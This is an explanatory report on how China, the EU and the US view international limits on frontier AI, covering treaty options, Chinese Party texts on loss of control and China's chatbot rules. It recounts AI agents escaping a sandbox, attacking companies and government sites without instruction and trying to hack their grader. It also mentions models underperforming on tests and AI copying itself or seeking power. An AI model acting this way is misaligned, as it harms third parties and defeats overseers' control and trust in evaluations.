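# Positions of China and European Union states on international limits to AI development

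## What would an international limit on AI development be?

An international limit on AI development is a commitment between states that restricts how companies and governments build artificial intelligence. Limits range from mild ones, such as two governments promising to warn each other when an AI system causes serious harm, to agreements that nobody may build a certain kind of AI system at all. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and, when developers set them up as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Because developers keep building more capable models, a treaty that listed today's frontier models by name would soon fail to cover the most capable ones.

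### The basic terms

Developers train such a model by passing enormous amounts of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its answers improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Legislators like the measure because a company can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries special risks. But compute is only a proxy for ability. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a fixed ceiling allows more capable models over time.

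Some developers keep a model's parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the parameters, which makes the model an open-weight model that anyone can run or alter. Nobody can recall the parameters once they are published, so a limit that applies only after publication comes too late.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. It could come from loss of control or from people using AI to make, for example, a biological weapon. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. It remains hypothetical, but people trying to build it take the prospect seriously. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence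 a thousand times more capable than people in every field, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The Trump administration has made the term "superintelligence" less clear by using "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reported on the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between Washington and Beijing in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. That dialogue is about AI, and its name is not a sign that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the strict sense.

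One route to superintelligence would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues in *When AI builds itself* that the full version of this process might raise the risk of losing control, and that the ways people secure, monitor and shape AI systems would then matter far more. The company has claimed that AI systems may be close to recursive self-improvement, but Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reported that critics were unconvinced.

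### Six kinds of limit

The proposals fall into six kinds, listed here from least to most strict. Each needs some form of verification, a way for the parties to check that the others comply.

1. Sharing information and incident reports. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel of this sort in September 2026, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. A government that joins restricts nobody's research. The other side would want to know that it is not keeping quiet about an accident, which is hard to tell from outside until the damage spreads. The promise is also worth little unless each government learns of incidents inside its own companies.

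2. Common testing with outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants every frontier company to give a team of outsiders continuing access like that of employees, which at Anthropic would include desks, badges and laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). Between governments the nearest thing is much weaker. Ahead of the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the American and Chinese sides would share testing methods, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. States that went further would have to verify that the evaluators saw the real model and that the company then released that same model. Between rivals this is awkward, since an inspector with enough access to test a model properly may also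 have enough to copy it.

3. Bans on particular uses, often called red lines. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls. A state can keep such a promise and still train any model it likes. Verification would have to reach inside military command systems, and it would depend on definitions. Of a broader military understanding that Trump and Xi reached in 2026, Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would satisfy it by approving an operation as a whole or would have to confirm each strike.

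4. Capability thresholds that trigger consultation or a halt. A threshold is a measured level of ability, for instance at breaking into computer networks unaided, at which an agreed duty begins. A working example comes from a company: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes, requires additional safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk. A treaty on the same pattern would oblige a government to consult the other parties, or to stop the developer. The parties would need to agree on the tests and run them on unreleased models. They would also have to rule out that a model had scored lower under test than it would perform in use.

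5. Caps on training compute, or a pause. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called in November 2026 for Congress to pause advanced AI development, VOA reported. A cap forbids training runs above a certain size, while a pause stops frontier development for a time. Inspectors would have to account for advanced chips and watch the data centres that hold them. Scientific American treats the sheer scale of this infrastructure as a complication for anyone trying to monitor a slowdown. Scale also helps the inspector, however, because a very large data centre is hard to hide. A compute cap may well be easier to check than a rule about military decisions, although it asks far more of the states that accept it.

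6. A prohibition of superintelligence. Ansari asked for this in the same message. The parties would have to verify an absence, in every country and without an end date, of something that nobody has built and for which no agreed test exists. In practice they would probably have to enforce the prohibition through capability thresholds or compute caps well below the forbidden level, so it would inherit the difficulties of both.

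### Why the question reached heads of government in 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment the company had placed them in and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Anthropic CEO Amodei, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader", the program that was scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI and had a case to make, but he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal.

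The attack gave officials a concrete case of AI systems doing damage that no person had ordered, though it did not show that people had fully lost control. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the whole internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and critics had dismissed earlier industry warnings as hype.

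In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. This is pacing rather than a pause, because development continues. His plan has three steps. The first is to bring in outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed itself only to this step. The second is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, for which the US government might have to waive its competition rules. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so that Chinese companies do not speed up while American ones hold back. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

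Anthropic's CEO expected least of a worldwide pause, the step that matters most for a treaty. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he mentioned such a pause only briefly and called an agreement on it unlikely. He also wrote that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, because the lead gives them room to slow down. An official in Beijing could fairly read this as asking China to accept second place.

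Other company heads endorsed the essay within days. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised outside evaluators the same access, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path. The endorsements committed them to less than the headlines suggested. According to Outlook India, Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did so could still use the stronger model internally to help build the next one.

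Politicians still quickly took up the idea of a slowdown. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that if the people developing the technology were clear about slowing down, "then we should be too". Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) described this as backing for a pause, but it quotes her only on slowing down and pacing.

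By December, Amodei had published a sequel to his essay in which he offered, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judged this close to worthless. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50 when the only safe course was to stop. After the sequel, he corrected the 50 to 85. Amodei himself called the waiting period a small first step. Fourteen days is short, but the rule restricts the right activity if recursive self-improvement is the danger, and a treaty could impose the same rule with a longer wait.

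### Who builds frontier models

The leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Google, and Britain is outside the EU. China also has a substantial AI industry, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among its best-known developers.

The clearest statements about China's lag concern chips, the scarce input to training. On 20 November 2026, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one Chinese buyers could get under licence. He said they had ordered few because they were trying to build their own supply, in which they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent has an interest in showing that American export controls work, and he gave no figure for the gap between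 Chinese and American models.

Chinese developers have also found ways around the shortage. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The US Commerce Department moved against the rentals on 16 November 2026 with new rules on remote access, so the estimate may prove too high. If it is right, an inspector checking compliance with a cap on training compute would miss close to two-fifths of China's advanced computing power by counting only the declared chips on Chinese soil.

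China can be many years behind in chips without being many years behind in models. Amodei warned against slowing so much that China catches up. Von der Leyen told the Parliament that models capable of hacking on a new scale would "soon be in the hands of adversaries". These warnings would not make much sense if Chinese laboratories were many years behind.

The EU is in a weaker position. Its best-known developer is Mistral, a French company, and the four company heads whose calls for pacing made news in September all run firms from outside the EU. When von der Leyen promised to invite "the main frontier labs" to talks, she was referring mostly to non-EU companies. The EU's influence over frontier development comes mainly from its law and its market.

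### The position of the United States

Donald Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle AI, Hürriyet Daily News reported. He called AI almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful management.

On the same day, Trump met Xi for the third time that year, after summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September, and the two expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI. The evidence for this agreement is thin, since no written statement from the talks contains it,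 as VOA noted. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Trump's refusal can be reconciled with his talks with Xi. So far he has accepted an alert channel, an exchange of testing methods and a spoken rule about military use, all of which are bilateral and unlikely to slow an American developer. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent similarly called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Some in Congress want much more, including Ansari, who has called for a pause and a ban. While Trump's policy holds, though, any Chinese or European proposal for capability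 thresholds, compute caps or a prohibition would have to proceed without the United States, whose companies lead the field.

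## What does China's leadership say about losing control of AI?

Xi Jinping says in the same speeches that AI must always remain under human control and that China should develop it fast. In November 2026, the Communist Party's main theory journal published a much stronger warning, that AI could threaten human survival. A speech by Xi binds the Chinese state far more than a journal article does, though foreign readers often treat both as China's position.

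### How to weigh a Chinese source

In China the Party sets policy and the government carries it out, so the statements that carry the most weight are those by Xi, the Party's general secretary, and formal decisions of its Central Committee. Officials at every level have to show that they are acting on them. But the wording is usually broad. It commits the state to a direction and leaves ministries to decide what to do, how soon, and whom to punish for failing.

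Lower-ranking writers repeat these statements almost word for word and build on them. On 1 December 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published an article by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, on how China should make AI safe and controllable. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (Zhang, 2026) opens with Xi's sentences from the previous July, calls them the fundamental guidance on the subject and then elaborates on them. Readers can learn a good deal about the current line from which sentences such writers choose to repeat.

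State plans and ministry documents assign tasks to particular agencies. Some are binding on companies, but others are only recommendations, including the AI Safety Governance Framework, the most detailed official Chinese text on extreme AI risk.

The Party's journals and newspapers rank below them. *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the Central Committee's theory journal, and an article's authority there depends heavily on who signed it. In April 2026 it published a long article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. According to Trivium China (2026), a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, Chen listed six kinds of threat to the country, from espionage and separatism to the technology contest between great powers, and brought up AI because of its use in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. The article is good evidence of what worries Chen's ministry. In July the journal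 published Wen (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a tool of people"), under "Wen Ping", a pen name used for commentaries. The journal's editors approve such pieces, so their views are acceptable to the Party, but no ministry has to act on them. Commentaries that appear only on *Qiushi*'s website rank lower still.

Statements by scholars and think tanks do not commit the Chinese government to anything. In January 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, printed a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the title *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Zeng said he would rather slow down slightly and get safety right. The next month China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, ran excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026), and its editors added that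 the views were not necessarily theirs. In July, Fudan University in Shanghai published a report on risk in an age of superintelligence, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). These publications show that people in China are allowed to discuss superintelligence in public, including in the Party's newspaper, but not that the government shares their worries.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations is a think tank with links to the intelligence services, so its president's publications probably reflect official thinking more closely than a professor's article does.

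Official Chinese statements at every level are hard to translate because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". An official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model escaping its developers' control, foreign spying or illegal posts on social media. Translators have to choose one English word, and readers who see "AI safety" will tend to think of loss of control.

### What Xi and the Central Committee have said

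In July 2024 the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, the meeting that traditionally sets economic and social reforms for the years ahead. In its decision, the Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety but did not mention frontier models or loss of control. The call appears in the part on public safety, near clauses on food and drugs, biosecurity and cybersecurity, which suggests that the drafters regarded AI as a source of accidents and disasters. The decision also covers generative AI in its part on culture, in a passage on managing the internet and public opinion, so the Party was treating AI as a medium to be controlled as well as a hazard.

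Xi went further in April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's leading body of about two dozen people. He said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable". The emergency systems suggest that the government wants to do more than censor chatbots, but they would be as useful against widespread AI fraud or a cyberattack as against a loss of control.

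On 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi repeated the list and added to it. He said China should take seriously both the "inherent" risks of the technology and the "derivative" risks that follow from its use. It should also prevent abuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control", as Zhang quotes him. This is the clearest statement on control from China's top leadership. But China had already used the phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so its appearance in Xi's speech is weak evidence that he had become more worried.

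In the same speech Xi compared AI to a *qianlima*, the horse of Chinese legend that covers a thousand li in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Two days later a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website wrote in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (求是网, 2026) that stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness. The commentator's examples of unsteadiness were biased algorithms, feeds that trap people in a single point of view, and the misuse of data, which are all ordinary problems of AI that people already use. Since the commentary was meant to explain the speech, these examples suggest that Xi's words about human control did not refer mainly to a machine that might escape its makers.

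A foreign negotiator could quote Xi in support of an incident channel, shared testing or joint emergency planning. Zhang similarly calls for countries to share information on risks and work together on safety tests, provided that China's security and development interests are protected. Nothing in Xi's July formula or the earlier decisions supports a cap on training compute or a pause.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

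Chinese standards bodies that work under the internet regulator have issued the Framework every September since 2024. It lists risks and recommends a countermeasure for each. Companies are not legally required to follow it, but regulators and standards committees draw on it when they write binding rules, which the next section covers.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, divided risks into those inside AI systems and those that arise when people use them. Most of its entries covered familiar risks, such as unreliable outputs, leaked data and discrimination. Its treatment of cyber risk focused on human attackers, who could use AI to find weaknesses in software, write malicious code and automate their attacks. An entry near the end, under ethics, said that AI might become uncontrollable in future. Such a system might acquire resources on its own,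 copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people. The entry brought scenarios discussed by Western researchers on existential risk into an official Chinese document. The framework presented them as a distant possibility and proposed general countermeasures, such as testing, traceable records and human oversight.

Version 2.0, published a year later, moved the prevention of loss of control from the end of the list to the opening principles and connected it to human survival. It also added a category of derivative risks to society, the term Xi would later use in Shanghai, and gave more attention to open-weight models, whose flaws can spread to everything other developers build on them. An appendix sketched a way of grading risk by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. This grading comes closest to the capability thresholds a treaty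 might use, because capability is one of its criteria, but no grade carries a duty to stop. The 2024 version raised concerns about AI copying itself and gathering resources, which differs from recursive self-improvement, and neither version limited the use of AI to build better AI.

Officials released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay and two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described it the next day while answering questions about the warnings from American AI researchers. According to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), he said that the authorities had reviewed and updated the classification of risks and made recommendations on technical safeguards and governance, and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting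 out of control". Guo did not connect the new version with a slowdown or single out autonomous agents or self-improvement. A third edition in three years shows that Chinese officials regularly review this subject, but nothing in his description suggests that China had set a limit that developers may not cross.

Meng Fanzhe discussed the Hugging Face attack in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (Meng, 2026), published on 6 August in the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*. He wrote that OpenAI's models had carried out every step from intrusion to control without instructions, and that governance had failed to keep up. He pointed to a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents that China had begun to prepare. His concern with attacks that no person had ordered differs from the 2024 Framework, which was written with people who attack using AI in mind.

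### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*, 智能爆发), AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The article did not call for slower development.

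Most English accounts translate the key term as "intelligence explosion", which the British mathematician I. J. Good coined in 1965 to mean recursive self-improvement that would soon leave human intelligence far behind. The usual Chinese translation of Good's term is *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸), in which *baozha* means an explosion like that of a bomb. The journal's phrase instead uses *baofa*, the word for volcanic eruptions, outbreaks of disease and sudden booms. Some Chinese readers therefore take the phrase in the looser sense of an "intelligence burst", jacquesthibs notes.

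*Hongqi Wengao*, a sister periodical of *Qiushi*, contains an example of the looser use. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang Jianlei (2026), one of three scholars the editors invited to write about AI, describes the field's recent history as running from the *baofa* of deep learning to the headlong rush of large models. Yang clearly means a boom, since that progress came from people publishing papers and buying chips, not from machines improving themselves. So the word alone cannot prove that the November article was about recursive self-improvement.

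The difference affects which measures the warning would support in a negotiation. If the journal meant an explosion in Good's sense, the natural remedy would be a limit on using AI systems to build their successors, perhaps a stricter form of the waiting period that Amodei offered. If it meant a burst of rapid progress from any cause, more monitoring and faster regulation would be enough, and Xi has already asked for both. The sentence about human survival describes a loss of control under either translation, because it refers to a system whose goals diverge so far from what people expect that it endangers them.

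According to jacquesthibs, the warning came from *Qiushi* itself, not from Xi or a minister, so its status is closer to that of the Wen Ping commentary than to that of Chen Yixin's signed article. Party officials across the country read *Qiushi* to learn how to talk about policy, and its editors considered the danger fit to put before them. The editors did not commit any part of the government to act on it.

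The article also does not seem to have been meant to hold back Chinese developers, some of whom are openly working towards what it describes. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AI that matches people at most tasks but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may not think a warning about human survival applies to them.

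### What do the warnings mean?

Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, says the article contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Researchers at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, also see official concern growing. Others regard the article as the journal's own opinion, and more sceptical observers think Chinese talk of AI safety is mostly about political control.

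The texts support Sheehan's view. Between 2024 and 2026, the idea that AI might escape human control moved from the back of a technical catalogue to its opening principles, and then to the Party's leading journal, *Qiushi*. The Hugging Face attack sped up this shift. Just over a week after the attack, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), which began by saying that what humanity had long feared had finally happened (Zhong, 2026). Zhong repeats the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, that the chance of AI getting completely out of control is 10 to 20%. Zhong also cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines, but sides with those who call the risk real.

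The commentary shows an understanding of the risk that goes beyond repeating other people's warnings. Zhong explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the Earth to do it. The commentary draws the lesson that an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a course of action its designers never thought of, so its actions as a whole can be unsafe even if everything the model says passes a safety check. This is a sound objection to relying on content filters, which China uses extensively.

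But if the November article in *Qiushi* had announced a new Party line, other writers should have repeated it, and the two most relevant pieces from the following fortnight did not. Ten days later, Fu Xiaoqiang, the president of the intelligence-linked think tank, wrote on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he was concerned with deepfakes, biased algorithms and "cognitive manipulation", which could damage social trust, change the public's mood and interfere with the state's decisions. He wanted officials to prepare for the worst, but he proposed a national network that would use AI to detect threats, under firmer Party leadership. Zhang's article of 1 December does mention systems getting out of control, in half a sentence, along with hallucinations and deepfakes. He took his guidance from Xi's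 speech in July and did not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival. Two weeks is a short time, and Zhang may have written his piece before the November article appeared. Still, this is what one would expect if that article expressed only the journal's own view.

The journal and its sister periodical have also published differing views. In June, Yang wrote in the sister periodical that the panic about machines replacing humans was a fog that could lead China into strategic misjudgement. He described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own, and said people should stop describing it as if it were a kind of subject. Yang wrote as a scholar, and the editors offered his view for readers' reference, which they presumably would not have done if the Party had settled the question.

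*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) argues that China's AI race cannot be separated from the need to preserve the Party's hold on power. David Cowhig, who translates Chinese policy texts, goes further in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026). He calls the talk of an AI doomsday a distraction and says that Chinese leaders have been asking how AI can serve a China guided by Xi Jinping Thought. He offers little argument for this, but Fu's article, the internet clause of the Third Plenum decision, and the risks that *Qiushi*'s website listed two days after Xi's speech all fit his description well.

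This account doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack. Nothing the agents did threatened the Party or spread a forbidden opinion, and both Zhong and Meng correctly described the danger as a machine pursuing a goal by means that nobody had approved. The sceptics are right that information control takes up more of the official literature, but that doesn't mean the rest is insincere. A ruling party that insists on controlling everything important has its own reason to fear a technology that nobody controls, and Chinese officials could want to limit such systems without sharing any Western ideas about existential risk.

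A better reason for caution is that the warnings are useful to Beijing. Zhong blames the incident on the American habit of leaving AI to the market, then faults the EU for regulating so strictly that it hampers innovation, implying that China has the right balance. The *People's Daily* commentator who interviewed Zeng Yi said that some developed countries were developing superintelligence with the accelerator pressed to the floor (People's Daily, 2026). Hugging Face's engineers had needed help to analyse the attack, but the safety guardrails on closed models blocked their requests, so they completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Meng concludes that this proves openness makes AI safer, a lesson that suits Chinese companies. It would be awkward for him to support a treaty that restricted the release of such models.

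Sheehan is probably right that official concern is growing, but so far it has changed what Chinese officials and Party writers say more than the policies they call for. Zhong, who takes loss of control as seriously as anyone in the Party press, writes that the answer is to speed up governance while developing AI, and by no means to refuse to develop it. Zeng Yi, by contrast, doubted that today's training methods could keep a superintelligence in line with human wishes, called for an international body with the power to act, and was willing to accept slower development. The Party's newspaper published Zeng's views, but Xi has not yet expressed them himself.

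## What do China's own rules require of AI developers?

Xi's call for AI to stay under human control binds companies only once ministries turn it into rules. So far, ministries have written strict rules for AI services offered to the Chinese public but very few for developing the models those services use.

### Separate measures instead of one AI law

Chinese regulators tend to issue a short set of rules each time a new kind of AI product worries them, a method officials call "small, fast, agile" lawmaking. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads most of this work.

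China's AI rules began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news, video and shopping apps. The rules required companies to intervene in what these systems promoted and gave users and gig workers some rights against them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning deepfakes and other synthetic media, followed in January 2023. Providers must watermark what their systems generate and make sure it does not harm the "nation's image". These two measures also created the algorithm registry, which regulators have used as the basis for most of their later controls.

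China's main rules for chatbots are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata (Mondaq, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*).

The newest measures, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions. According to Zhang Wenjia and Cai Muhan (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, the provider of a service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send the authorities a safety assessment. Work assistants and scientific research tools are exempt if they involve no lasting emotional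 interaction, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). An agent that writes software or runs experiments would therefore normally be exempt.

China published these measures on 10 April, three months before they took effect, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The government could probably issue a rule on dangerous capabilities within a year, without waiting for the legislature.

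The legislature itself has done little on AI. In October 2025 it amended the Cybersecurity Law to add a single article on AI, in force since 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI, improving ethical rules for it, and monitoring and assessing its risks, but it sets no limits on developers.

Chinese officials promised a general AI law in 2026 but set no date for it. In March the legislature's Standing Committee planned only "further research" on one, as Cao and Jiang (2026) reported in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*. In May the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, but none of the 14 bills it planned to submit that year was an AI law, according to the National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). ECNS's summary of the Standing Committee's own agenda, *China outlines legislative priorities for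 2026* (2026), does not mention one either. On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, again promised faster work. China still had no national law specifically on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

### What a company must do before it offers a chatbot

The detailed requirements, starting with those for training data, are in a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it when they handle filings, so companies seeking approval have good reason to follow it.

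Before collecting data from a website or supplier, the company checks a sample. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It checks again after collection and then filters the remaining data.

Next, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions that could draw bad answers from the model, and updates them every month. They must cover 31 listed risks, with the most questions on political content and discrimination. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by training its model to refuse all questions about China.

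| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the risk questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
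| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The company can run all these tests itself. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, noted in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that the 2024 draft did not require testers to try to trick the model, so a model could pass and still answer a forbidden question if a user rephrased it. Bit Wise also cites a technology worker in Beijing who says companies can conceal forbidden training data. But officials often ask for more than the standard requires. NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of 97%.

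The company then writes a security self-assessment. It files its algorithms with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Chinese lawyers who described the process to Bit Wise in spring 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* called the algorithm filing largely a formality. For the generative AI filing, the company submits its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data. It also opens test accounts so officials or their contractors can try the model before release. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

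The filing procedure was poorly formalised in 2024 and kept changing. It has since become faster, at least in Beijing, where the city government says filing takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who say that many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan says regulators treated registration like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan. An office that can test a product before launch and block its release has the powers of a licensing authority.

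By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the generative AI filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That figure counts services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. Another 955 products that only call on a filed model had completed a simpler local registration. Products already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. Filings totalled 64 at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator accepted almost 500 more in the next ten months, so it was not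 using the filing to hold the industry back.

### After the launch

The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after an important update. Officials also run national clean-up campaigns. In 2025 they targeted unfiled models and checked how companies managed training data and labelled content. By June 2025, 15 platforms in Shanghai, working under the city's internet regulator, had removed about 820,000 items of illegal content and taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline, according to Mondaq's review. The first phase of the 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products nationwide, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

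Companies must also report accidents. Rules the CAC issued in September 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a larger cybersecurity incident to their provincial office. Under a separate guide for generative AI, which ranks incidents in four grades, providers should report serious ones immediately. Such reports matter for the alert channel between Washington and Beijing, but the examples Mondaq gives from the guide are mass data leaks and grave breaches of "core socialist values". A Chinese company whose agents broke out of an internal test might conclude that it did not have to report the breakout unless it also caused an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

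### Training, dangerous capabilities and internal use

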